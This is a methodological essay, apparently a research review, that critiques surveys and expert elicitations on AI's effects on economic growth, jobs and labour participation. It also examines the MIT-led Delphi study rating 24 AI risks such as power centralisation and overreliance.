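The variance within scenarios is much smaller. The forecasters' uncertainty about growth in a given scenario contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47. Their disagreement about growth in the same scenario, such as 8 percent versus 6 percent, contributes 0.19. The total variance is about 6.05, and 89 percent of it lies between scenarios. Cunningham would be right about these two people, because their disagreement about AI (0.65) is more than three times their disagreement about economics (0.19).

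The real economists gave the opposite pattern. The table shows each source's share of the total variance, in percent.

| Source of variance | Invented pair, growth in 2030 | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 8 | 78.7 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3 | 16.1 | 39.7 |
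| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 11 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the economists' pooled forecast for growth in 2030, 94.9 percent of the variance lies within scenarios, and most of that is each economist's own uncertainty. Learning which scenario had arrived would therefore do little to reduce their uncertainty. The forecast's standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points. It falls only to 1.36 if progress is slow or moderate, and rises to 1.98 if progress is rapid.

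Karger and colleagues conclude that the economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement over how fast AI will progress accounts for a tiny share of the variance in their forecasts, partly because of how the method works. It multiplies the spread in the scenarios' probabilities by the square of the difference in growth between scenarios. The economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario, so even wide disagreement over its probability would add little variance.

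Two other findings support this. The economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median chance forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' answers overlap heavily. In February 2026, the economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario twice the probability that the original economists had, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was the same, 2.5 percent.

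One limit that Karger and colleagues concede is that each scenario combines mental and physical abilities, so two people could answer for "rapid" with different machines in mind. One might imagine excellent software and clumsy robots, for example, and the other excellent robots. The method would treat any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the written explanations suggest that people who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster software and slower robots. This is reasonable evidence, but it covers only the assumptions that people wrote down.

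The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave no separate 10th or 90th percentiles for them. It therefore counts disagreement over whether AI progress will be slow or moderate, where the economists' probabilities differ most, as disagreement about economics. A rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that this disagreement accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in growth for 2030. Counting it as disagreement about AI would make AI's share several times larger than 0.3 percent, but still much smaller than the roughly 14 percent left for economics.

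Karger and colleagues had to exclude some answers because they were incoherent. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expect growth of about 4.5 percent if it happens, but be nearly certain that overall growth will be between 2 and 3 percent. No forecast for the other scenarios can make these answers consistent. The researchers report in the main text that such cases made up 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers, depending on the question, but their appendix table shows about 6 to 16 percent. The figure reached 42 percent for the general public. Answers that combine a high chance of rapid progress with a large effect are the most likely to be excluded, so dropping them probably makes disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. Some answers may also have been excluded only because the curve the researchers fitted to three percentiles did not match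 the forecaster's beliefs.

Cunningham was also describing a wider debate, which includes people at AI companies who expect extraordinary growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations, and that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Their result for 2030 seems sound for the economists they recruited, but it doesn't show that the loudest public opponents would agree about AI if they compared their views.

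### What the scenarios leave open after 2030

The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, but half the forecasts are for 2050. An economist who assumes slow progress to 2030 must still decide what happens over the next 20 years. One may expect AI to stall, and another may expect it to reach the rapid scenario's abilities by 2035. Any gap between their 2050 forecasts "under slow progress" would count as a disagreement about economics under this method.

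This probably explains part of why disagreement within scenarios makes up a much larger share of the variance in participation forecasts for 2050 than for 2030. The share rises from 11.6 to 39.7 percent among the economists and from 15.5 to 61.7 percent among the AI experts. Some of the increase must be real disagreement about jobs, since effects have more time to diverge, but the survey can't separate this from disagreement about AI in the 2030s and 2040s. The case against Cunningham is therefore weaker for 2050 than for 2030.

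The gap between forecasts for different scenarios is also hard to interpret. If an economist expects powerful AI by 2040 whichever scenario occurs, the slow and rapid scenarios differ only in when it arrives. The economist may then give similar forecasts for 2050 under both, even if they expect AI to transform the labour market. Organisers could ask how likely AI is to reach the rapid scenario's abilities by 2040 if progress is slow until 2030. They could also describe what AI can do in 2050 under each scenario, although that would lengthen an already long survey.

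### Would rapid AI cost ten million jobs?

The survey's best-known result is that rapid AI progress would lower labor force participation to 55 percent by 2050, with about half of the fall, or some ten million lost jobs, due to AI. Karger and colleagues state it this way in their abstract and, almost word for word, in their online summary. The researchers calculated the ten million figure from two medians, and no respondent forecast it directly.

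The US labor force participation rate was 62 percent in February 2026. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 59.2 percent in the slow scenario and 55.0 percent in the rapid one. Karger and colleagues treat the slow scenario's 2.8-point fall as what would happen without AI, and attribute the other 4.2 points of the rapid scenario's 7-point fall to AI. That is about 11 million of the country's about 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million.

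The gap between the forecasts for two scenarios would be a causal estimate only if the scenarios differed in nothing except AI. A conditional forecast describes what the world will probably look like if rapid progress has happened, and such a world may be unusual in other ways. For instance, rapid progress is more likely if no war interrupts the supply of chips and investors stay confident. Those conditions would also help people find work, so the comparison could hide some of AI's damage. A government that sped up AI might also restrict immigration, which would reduce the number of working-age adults, and the effect of that policy would then look like an effect of AI. Karger and colleagues warn in a footnote that the gap is not a cleanly identified causal effect, but their online summary omits the warning.

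The slow scenario is also a poor proxy for a world without AI. In it, the economists expect generative AI to assist 25 percent of work hours in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. If this AI also displaces workers, subtracting the slow forecast leaves them out. The US Congressional Budget Office projects labor force participation of about 62 percent in 2050, nearly 3 percentage points (about eight million people) above the economists' slow forecast. The economists may expect even slow AI progress to reduce participation, or they may simply have extended the decline of the past two decades.

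Describing a forecast fall in labour force participation as "lost jobs" adds an interpretation. People leave the labour force when they give up looking for work, but also when they retire early or decide that their household no longer needs a second income. Several respondents imagined people leaving by choice, and one economist wrote that AI might make people so wealthy that they prefer leisure. Other economists expected people to drop out because their skills had become worthless. Both outcomes would lower participation, but only the second is a harm.

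The number is uncertain even as a conditional forecast. With the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for the rapid scenario, the same subtraction gives a range from 37 million fewer people in the labour force to 5 million more. The economists give that scenario only a 14 percent chance. Their unconditional forecast for 2050 is 0.9 points below the slow one, or about 2.4 million people. This difference is a fairer summary of what they expect AI to do beyond the slow scenario, although it has the same causal problems.

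### Forecasts of what policies would do

Karger and colleagues asked more directly causal questions about six policies, telling respondents to estimate how each by itself would change growth and labor force participation and to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. That instruction matters because a government is most likely to guarantee everyone a job during a slump, when participation may be falling for other reasons.

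The economists expected a job guarantee to raise participation in 2030 by one or two points, depending on the scenario, the largest gain from any of the policies. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by two points. But only 13.7 percent of them supported the job guarantee, compared with 57.1 percent of the public, while 37.4 percent of economists and 47.9 percent of the public supported the basic income. The public's forecasts for growth and participation differed only moderately from the economists', so different expectations about the economy probably explain little of the gap in support.

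Retraining for displaced workers had the most support among the economists, at 71.8 percent. More generous unemployment insurance came second, at 62.3 percent, although their median forecast was that it would not change growth or labour force participation. Some of its supporters valued it as a way to keep society stable, which neither measure captures.

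## What do polls of economists say about AI, jobs, wages and growth?

Karger and colleagues tried to recruit dozens of famous economists for their eight-hour survey, and two took part. The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, regularly gets answers from economists of that standing because they can respond to a short statement by ticking a box.

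### How the Clark Center's panels work

The Center keeps two standing panels, one American and one European, with more than 80 economists in total, most of them professors at leading universities. For each statement, members choose strongly agree, agree, uncertain, disagree or strongly disagree, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. They can add a comment, and the Center publishes each vote under the economist's name. Membership stays fixed from one poll to the next but changes over the years. Between a poll in 2023 and one in May 2026, six people left the US panel and ten joined.

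The Center reports votes weighted by confidence. An answer's share is the sum of the confidence scores of everyone who gave it, divided by the total for all voters. The Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* lists each vote in the 2023 poll, which 38 of the 41 US members answered. Eighteen agreed that AI would substantially raise growth, 19 were uncertain and one disagreed. Their confidence scores total 79, 87 and 7, so the weighted result is 46 percent agreeing, 50 percent uncertain and 4 percent disagreeing.

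Weighting answers by confidence changed little here, but one person can tip a close result. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 and wrote, "I am confident that this is uncertain." If she had put her confidence at 1, agreement would have led "uncertain" by 48.2 percent to 47.6.

It is also unclear what the confidence scores measure. Hoxby answered "uncertain" but was confident that nobody had yet produced a convincing analysis. Richard Thaler of Chicago, who was also uncertain, gave his confidence as 1 and commented that the effect seemed unlikely, "but who knows?" On the European panel, Christian Leuz agreed but gave his confidence as 2, because he thought the increase could be almost any size. The confidence weights therefore reflect different things for different panelists, and unlike the weights in Cooke's classical model, they don't depend on how well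 anyone has done on test questions.

### The polls in order

The earliest relevant poll was about automation in general. In February 2014 the Initiative on Global Markets (2014), as the Center was then called, asked US economists about jobs and wages. More than three-quarters agreed that automation had not reduced employment in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists*. A third, the largest group, agreed that technology was "a central reason why median wages have been stagnant".

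In September 2017 both panels considered whether, if "labor market institutions and job training" were held fixed, robots and AI would probably cause a substantial rise in "the number of workers in advanced countries who are unemployed for long periods". Chicago Booth Review reported that the European panel was divided and that nearly a quarter of its members were uncertain. Patrick Honohan, a former governor of Ireland's central bank, objected that ruling out changes in training and institutions "loads the question in direction of unemployment".

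The table gives the later results in percent, with "strongly agree" counted as "agree" and "strongly disagree" as "disagree". Each statement was that the cause would lead to the effect.

| Poll | Cause | Claimed effect | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, US | "Use of artificial intelligence over the next ten years" | "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income", for the US and Western Europe, "over the subsequent two decades" | 46 | 50 | 4 |
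| 2023, Europe | Same | Same | 42 | 53 | 5 |
| Late 2025, US | "Adoption of artificial intelligence" | Same increase, "over the next ten years" | 46 | 47 | 8 |
| May 2026, US | "Use of artificial intelligence over the next ten years" | "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries" | 9 | 66 | 25 |
| May 2026, US | Same | "a negative impact on the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers", again in "advanced countries" | 51 | 36 | 13 |

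The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* describes the European answers of late 2025 as similar to the American ones. In May 2026 the Clark Center also asked its US panel whether AI would bring "substantially greater uncertainty about the likely returns to investment in education". According to its *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), 69 percent agreed, the clearest result of the three.

### Have the answers moved?

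The percentages on growth hardly changed between 2023 and late 2025, but the 2023 statement was about growth roughly between 2033 and 2053, while the late 2025 statement was about growth in the next ten years. If the panelists read both statements carefully, the same share of them now expects the effect about a decade sooner, which would be a large change.

Some economists probably didn't read the first statement carefully. Eric Maskin of Harvard was uncertain in 2023 because a very substantial increase in growth "may take longer than 10 years", although the statement allowed thirty years. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, the only member of the European panel who disagreed, said one reason was that ten years is far too soon for an invention to change GDP. Economists who thought the first statement allowed only ten years were answering nearly the same question both times, and their answers may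 not have changed at all.

The polls can't be used to track economists' views on unemployment over time, because the statements differed. The 2017 statement was about long-term unemployment with policy held fixed. In late 2025, the European panel considered a simpler statement about unemployment rates, but it covered only the US and Western Europe. The American statement of May 2026 covered all advanced countries.

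The statements on earnings and education repeat an earlier US poll word for word, but some economists' comments changed. In the earlier poll, Daron Acemoglu of MIT wrote that higher education would most likely remain protected from AI. In 2026 he wrote that AI was creating "huge uncertainty about the labor market and jobs", which would affect education even if highly skilled workers were not harmed.

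### One statement, many forecasts

The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* has defined its adjectives since September 2022. An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to "make a difference that matters for the behavior involved", and "measurable" if its direction is clear but experts might disagree about whether it is substantial. These definitions work tolerably for a cigarette tax, where the behaviour involved is smoking, but they leave each panelist to choose a threshold when the question is about the growth of a whole economy.

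Take the late-2025 statement that AI will lead to a substantial increase in growth over the next ten years, and four invented economists.

| Economist | Extra growth expected from AI, points a year | Smallest increase they call substantial | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | Agree |
| B | 5 | 1 | Agree |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | Disagree |
| D | Even odds of 0 or 3 | 1 | Uncertain |

If income per person would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, A expects it to be 28 percent higher after ten years and B expects it to have almost doubled, yet they give the same answer. A and C make the same forecast but give opposite answers.

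When the European panel considered the statement, Olivier Blanchard gave AI a more than 50 percent chance of adding at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics suggested 0.6 to 1.3 points and called that significant. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD expected growth to rise, but not by a large amount, and wrote that the word "substantial" was key.

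"Increase" is ambiguous too. In the 2023 European poll, John Vickers of Oxford assumed that it meant an increase relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout, an economist in Barcelona, ticked "agree", saying he was certain of more growth in that sense but uncertain whether growth would exceed that of past decades. If AI only offsets the drag on growth from an ageing population, a panelist could reasonably agree or disagree, depending on the comparison.

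Respondents can also read "over the next ten years" in different ways. Someone who expects no effect until year eight and a large one afterwards could disagree if they consider the average over the decade, but agree if they consider only its end.

The word "unemployment" causes the most trouble for anyone interested in diffuse risks, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, as a share of the labour force. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 59 have jobs and three are looking for one, which gives a rate of 4.8 percent. If five people then lose their jobs to AI and keep looking for work, the rate jumps to 12.9 percent. If they give up looking, it rises only to 5.3 percent. Erik Hurst of Chicago commented in May 2026 that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered participation rather than raised unemployment, and James Stock of Harvard thought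 that outcome more likely this time as well. An economist who expects the fall in participation that Karger and colleagues' respondents forecast could therefore disagree with the statement, and a reader might find that vote reassuring.

### What "uncertain" can mean

Economists who answered "uncertain" gave at least five different reasons in their comments. Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought it was too early to know anything. Thaler leaned towards no, while Maskin leaned towards yes but expected the effect later. Karl Whelan of University College Dublin thought the effect was probably positive but could not tell whether it would be substantial. David Autor of MIT expected big effects in both directions, with faster science on one side and perhaps "social chaos" on the other, and did not know which would outweigh the other.

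Asking for probabilities would show how these economists differ. Thaler might have said 20 percent and Autor 50. Two-thirds of the weighted vote on unemployment in May 2026 was "uncertain", and the total doesn't show whether respondents meant "probably not, but I can't rule it out" or "quite possibly". A finance ministry would prepare very differently for those two answers.

### Polls with other designs

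The Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists in 2026 whether AI would improve workers' lives or cost them their jobs. OODA Loop's *How 16 top economists think AI will change the job market* excerpts the resulting article. Answers from so few people are hard to summarise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and two expected gains. Someone could fairly report this as "most don't expect job losses" or as "more than twice as many expect losses as gains". If two of the five changed their minds, the second summary would no longer be true.

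In Europe, the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research run a joint panel (CfM-CEPR). *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) summarizes its May 2023 survey. Most members expected AI to lift global growth to between 4 and 6 percent a year over the next decade, compared with about 4 percent in the past. This range is more informative than "substantial", but its low end is the past average, so it includes little or no increase. At 4 percent a year, the world economy would grow by 48 percent in ten years, and at 6 percent by 79 percent. Most members also expected no effect on employment, while the rest split between higher and lower unemployment, and most stressed how unsure they were. The summary uses employment and unemployment almost interchangeably, which is risky given Hurst's point about participation.

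In May 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) found that 47 percent of chief economists, whose work is closer to business, expected net job losses from AI. The newest survey, by Indeed Hiring Lab in July 2026, covered 120 US economists and other labour-market experts, though only 70 to 100 answered several of the AI questions. Over the next year, 52 percent expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment, 35 percent expected a net gain and 13 percent expected no effect. More expected downward pressure on the wages of college graduates (57 percent) than on those of workers without a degree (34 percent). Nearly all expected higher productivity within three years, but only 4 percent expected a transformative rise. This is consistent with the Clark Center's 46 percent on growth, because a one-off productivity gain of 5 percent spread over ten years adds only about half a percentage point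 a year to growth, which an economist could reasonably not consider substantial.

Indeed also asked for numerical forecasts. On average, the panel expected unemployment to rise from 4.2 percent to about 4.4 percent by the end of 2026 and stay there until mid-2027, counting all causes, not just AI. Reporting only the 52 percent would make the panel sound far more worried than its forecasts suggest.

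### What the format is good for

Agree-disagree polls have advantages over longer elicitations. Organisers can run one within weeks of a new development, and others can repeat it. The Economic Society of Australia's *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017) repeated the Clark Center's 2017 poll a month later, changing only "advanced countries" to Australia. Answers are named, so readers can check what an economist said before and whether the reasons hold up. Members don't revise their votes after seeing a median, so their agreement can't come from the feedback that narrows a Delphi panel. The AI statements also contain no baseline figure to anchor on.

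Publishing the economists' names may also push them toward answering "uncertain", because a professor who publicly agrees that AI will cause mass unemployment risks looking foolish in ten years. The Center could test this by collecting one round of votes anonymously.

Nobody will be able to score these answers properly. If unemployment in rich countries is one percentage point higher in 2036, judges will have to decide whether that rise is substantial and whether AI caused it. Karger and colleagues' unconditional forecasts, which have numbers and dates, at least avoid both problems.

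The polls also contain little about who gains and who loses control. None of those described here mentions the labour share. The earlier US poll included a statement that AI was likely to have "a measurable impact in increasing income inequality". Autor commented that the opposite was slightly more likely, while Acemoglu expected less educated workers to bear most of the burden. In 2017 the panels considered whether robots and AI would create gains large enough that they "could be used to compensate" the losers, a statement that economists can agree with even if they expect no compensation. Richard Portes of London Business School replied that the real question was whether anyone would compensate the losers, and that experience suggested not.

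On power, the Clark Center has asked whether antitrust investigations would increase competition among AI firms, and in 2026 the European panel considered the risks of relying on foreign AI and cloud computing. Neither question addresses Kulveit and colleagues' worry that governments and firms will need people less. Acemoglu came closest in his comment on the unemployment statement, which made a point the poll's answer options could not record. He wrote that the outcome depends on choices by AI companies, and that a path better for workers exists but "that's not what is pursued".

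The best defence of the format is that policymakers often need to know only the direction of a change. Suppose an education ministry is deciding whether to steer more students into narrow professional degrees. It learns that 69 percent of a panel of eminent economists expect the returns to education to become less certain, and that Judith Chevalier of Yale thinks this is especially true of specific training such as law school. That is a decent reason to keep courses broad, and knowing whether the uncertainty will grow by a tenth or a half would hardly change the decision. Polls that show wide uncertainty about unemployment are also useful, because they make it harder for a minister to claim that economists have settled the question.

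This defence fails when the size of the effect determines the response, as when a government decides how much to set aside for unemployment benefits. It also assumes the panel is judging the quantity the policymaker cares about. A minister worried about people losing their livelihoods would find only 9 percent agreement in May 2026 that unemployment will rise substantially. The minister could easily miss that some of the same economists expect displaced workers to drop out of the unemployment figures.

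## How did 272 experts rate AI's slow-moving risks?

The MIT-led Delphi study covered three subjects that the economists' polls hardly touched on: who holds power, whether people still make their own decisions, and whether citizens can agree on basic facts. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 panelists how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. About nine of the 24 are diffuse.

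### Three rounds and 100 points

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. For each risk in their specialties, panelists spread 100 points over five severity classes, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each class of harm was in the five years to September 2030. An expert who gave 10 points to negligible, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 25 to severe and 15 to catastrophic would be estimating a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and, with the classes numbered from 1 to 5, a mean severity of 3.15.

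Panelists rated the risks under two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues kept this description short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

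The panelists also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each actor was for addressing it.

The first round ran in September 2025. In October and November, panelists saw histograms of the group's ratings and the other experts' anonymous comments, with a summary above the comments. In the published example, on the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, the summary is labeled "AI-Generated Summary" and there are 12 comments. Giving panelists reasons as well as numbers is better practice than in many Delphi studies. But the summary also included the balance of opinion (on mitigations, "skepticism dominates"), which could push people towards the majority as a median does.

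The questionnaire already contained each person's earlier answers, so anyone who didn't want to change them could move on. Of the panel, 214 people (79 percent) finished all three rounds.

### The ratings

The table shows the average probability, in percent, that panelists gave to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, with 95 percent confidence intervals where Saeri and colleagues state them. The first two risks are included for comparison. The 17 percent for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, a trade news site.

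| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5 (16.9–26.4) | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0 (15.1–27.5) | 12 |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0 (12.1–24.8) | 11 |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6 (12.0–21.6) | 7 |

Saeri and colleagues report that experts rated competitive dynamics, a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, at about 17 percent under business as usual. Governance failure, which 155 people said they knew about, was rated at about 14 percent. Inequality and unemployment were rated at 11 percent even with mitigations, so the figure without them was presumably higher. All 24 risks, including overreliance on AI, loss of human agency and loss of a shared reality, stayed at 5 percent or more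 with mitigations.

Panelists expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths and from environmental harm by less than a third. One panelist thought racing would be fairly easy to reduce, for example if developers insured each other and policed each other's safety. Another wrote that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition", and that antitrust moves slowly. If many others read the scenario that way, the 11 percent estimate for power centralisation reflects what they expect from AI safety rules, not from a government determined to break up large companies.

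Averages are a poor guide to what a typical panelist thought. If 64 of the 80 experts on power centralisation had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and the other 16 had put it at 70 percent, the average would be 18 percent, an estimate none of them gave, and the median would be 5 percent. The confidence interval for this invented panel would run from about 12.3 to 23.7 percent, very close to the published one. Other patterns would fit too, but if most of the 80 had answered near 18 percent, the interval would be much narrower. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the panelists "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

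### What counts as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues defined the five classes for ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy. Three of these areas illustrate how the scale works.

| Class | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
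| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

An outcome needs to meet only one of a class's criteria to belong to it, so "18 percent catastrophic" covers very different events. The catastrophic class starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which equates each death with $100,000. The substantial class ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues concede that the criteria may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with outcomes that kill more than 100 million people. A loss of $100 billion, by contrast, is about a tenth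 of one percent of annual world output.

The financial column also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic class originally began at $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. They left the gap because a sixth class would have made the task harder. One panelist rating inequality and unemployment asked which class to choose for a loss in the gap. If an expert rounds such a loss up, its whole probability counts as catastrophic instead of severe, and the study's headline result uses the catastrophic class.

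Financial loss is an especially hard measure to apply to inequality. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, about three quarters of it in the nonfarm business sector, so one percentage point of that sector's labour share is worth more than $200 billion a year. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the share to fall by 1.2 points by 2030, from all causes. If AI caused half of that, an expert who counted it as a loss to workers would record a catastrophe within a single year, while one who saw it as a transfer from workers to shareholders would record no financial loss. A panelist made a similar point about jobs. If a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lose a year's work, the loss is $100 billion, even if society as a whole is doing well.

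Panelists also disagreed about how to count harm. Several used a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year ($100 billion spread over five years), while another compared one year's damage with the full $100 billion. One panelist rating unequal performance across groups asked whether the scale measured all harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. That distinction matters most for slow risks, because inequality and environmental damage were growing long before AI and would continue without it.

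Without a natural unit for these harms, panelists used whatever they could count. One judged power centralisation partly by how much investors would lose if large AI companies forced new ones to close. For loss of human agency, one started from past losses above $10,000 and another from suicides linked to using AI as a therapist. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panelists may have found security harms easier to picture on the scale than gradual social and economic shifts, which could have influenced the ratings. The comments suggest that this could lower or raise ratings, since an expert who can't picture the harm may put the points on the lower classes, while one who adds up every job lost to AI quickly reaches the top class.

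### A harm that takes thirty years

If AI causes losses of $2 billion in the first year, $4 billion in the second, and so on up to $60 billion in the thirtieth, the 30-year total is $930 billion, well inside the catastrophic class. The total for the first five years is only $30 billion, which falls into the gap. A loss that starts at $1 billion a year and doubles every three years adds up to about $3.9 trillion over 30 years but only $8.4 billion over the first five, so it would count as severe. Experts who expected this growth to continue would give the same rating as experts who expected the losses to stop in 2030.

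The problem is worse for harms that can't be measured in money. An expert might be certain that governments will rely on machines so heavily that democracy collapses worldwide in 2055, but that the only sign by 2030 will be slight irregularities. That expert should put all 100 points for democratic norms on "negligible". The rating would be correct, but a reader would take it to mean that the expert was not worried. The classes also don't show whether a change has passed a tipping point, so a collapse that had become unavoidable by 2029 would get the same rating as one that a single election could still prevent.

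Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because a shorter one might have tied the answers too closely to current AI, and 10 to 15 years would have added a lot of uncertainty without clearly making the results more useful. That is reasonable for a study that compares cyberattacks with fraud. For the slow risks, a second question would have helped, such as how likely the change is to become very hard to reverse by 2030. Readers can infer little about a slow harm's eventual size from a low rating. A high rating, such as the one for power centralisation, means that some experts expect the worst very soon or that they read the scale generously.

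### Why overreliance came eighth and twentieth

Overreliance on AI ranked much higher among the panel's top concerns than it did by severity, and Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. People may choose risks outside their own field that are in the news, or they may care about something that the severity scale doesn't capture.

There are good reasons to believe the second explanation. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI, weaker social ties and a loss of autonomy, but none of the ten areas of harm covers these. Panelists had to translate them into deaths, dollars or rights. One cited lawyers who had filed court papers with invented references, which could cost $10,000 in a single case, enough to fall in the minor class of harm. The ten areas also leave out harm to AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their charts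 and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. That warning would also apply, at least in part, to overreliance.

Time is probably another reason. The question about concerns also specified the years 2025 to 2030, but some panelists clearly looked further ahead. One chose overreliance because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and said they had passed over risks that were more probable but easier to fix. Another chose loss of human agency because the worst outcomes might be preventable only in the next five years, even if they came later. These are good reasons for concern about a diffuse risk, but panelists had no way to express them when answering the severity question.

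Researchers could test the two explanations against each other with the study's data, which Saeri and colleagues have published. If the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated it as fairly mild and still chose it as a top concern, the scale is probably responsible. If most of the votes came from people without that expertise, news coverage is a better explanation.

The experts' concerns were spread widely. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6 each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5 percent on average.

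### Where the panel agreed

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90 percent of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent had to be equal to it. The supplement gives the second figure as 50 percent, which can change whether a panel reaches consensus. Suppose that 20 experts rate how vulnerable AI users are to power centralisation, and 11 choose 5, eight choose 4 and one chooses 2. The median is 5, and 95 percent of the answers are within a point of it, but only 55 percent are equal to it. The panel has reached consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

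The real panel agreed that users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. Across all risks, the panelists reached consensus on 81 percent of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of 5, but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The contrast is partly arithmetic. Because 5 is the top of the scale, the median can be 5 only if at least half the panel chose 5, which almost automatically satisfies the supplement's second condition. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee similar agreement, because a panel split evenly between 2 and 4 can produce it.

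Saeri and colleagues did not apply the rule to severity, because each expert gave a distribution rather than a single rating. This was sensible, since forcing experts to choose one class would have hidden their uncertainty. But it means the study's best-known numbers, the chances of catastrophe, have no test of agreement, and severity is where the panel disagreed most about extreme outcomes. The disagreement was larger for risks without historical precedent, which they say include power centralisation.

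The researchers think experts disagree about responsibility mostly because their values differ, and the comments on slow risks support this. One panelist argued that chatbot makers are no more responsible for call-centre workers than solar panel makers are for coal miners, and that the duty falls on the employers who adopt the technology. Another blamed cloud companies for inequality because they favour large customers over small start-ups when computing power is scarce. On loss of human agency, one expert held the user primarily responsible and another the developer.

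Better evidence seems unlikely to settle disagreement about vulnerability to governance failure, although Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability in general as largely factual. One panelist wrote that governments can't be vulnerable to governance failure, because failing at your job is not a harm to you. A clearer definition might change that rating, but evidence could not.

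### Did anyone change their mind?

Saeri and colleagues give no statistics on how far the ratings moved between rounds, so the paper doesn't show whether the panel converged. In written comments, some participants explained why they changed their ratings. One raised their severity ratings for competitive dynamics after reading the other comments and deciding that quite severe disasters could be traced back to racing. Another changed their rating of schools' vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after being persuaded that schools use many AI tools and supervise them poorly. Others kept their ratings. "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating," wrote one who thought that every actor was at least highly vulnerable to false information.

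Delphi organisers hope for changes like these, because people gave reasons for them other than the group's median. But Saeri and colleagues selected three to five comments per risk for being clear, concrete and representative, and a panelist who moved a rating towards the middle of the histogram without commenting would have left nothing to select.

The pre-filled answers make it harder to interpret how much ratings changed between rounds. A rating that stays the same for three rounds may reflect a firm judgment or a tired expert clicking through. The group's histogram pulls people towards the middle while the pre-filled answer encourages them to stay where they were, so little overall movement would not prove that the feedback had no effect. Organisers could separate the two effects by leaving the boxes empty for a random half of the panel, but this would mean more work for people who already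 had dozens of ratings to give.

### How much the percentages can bear

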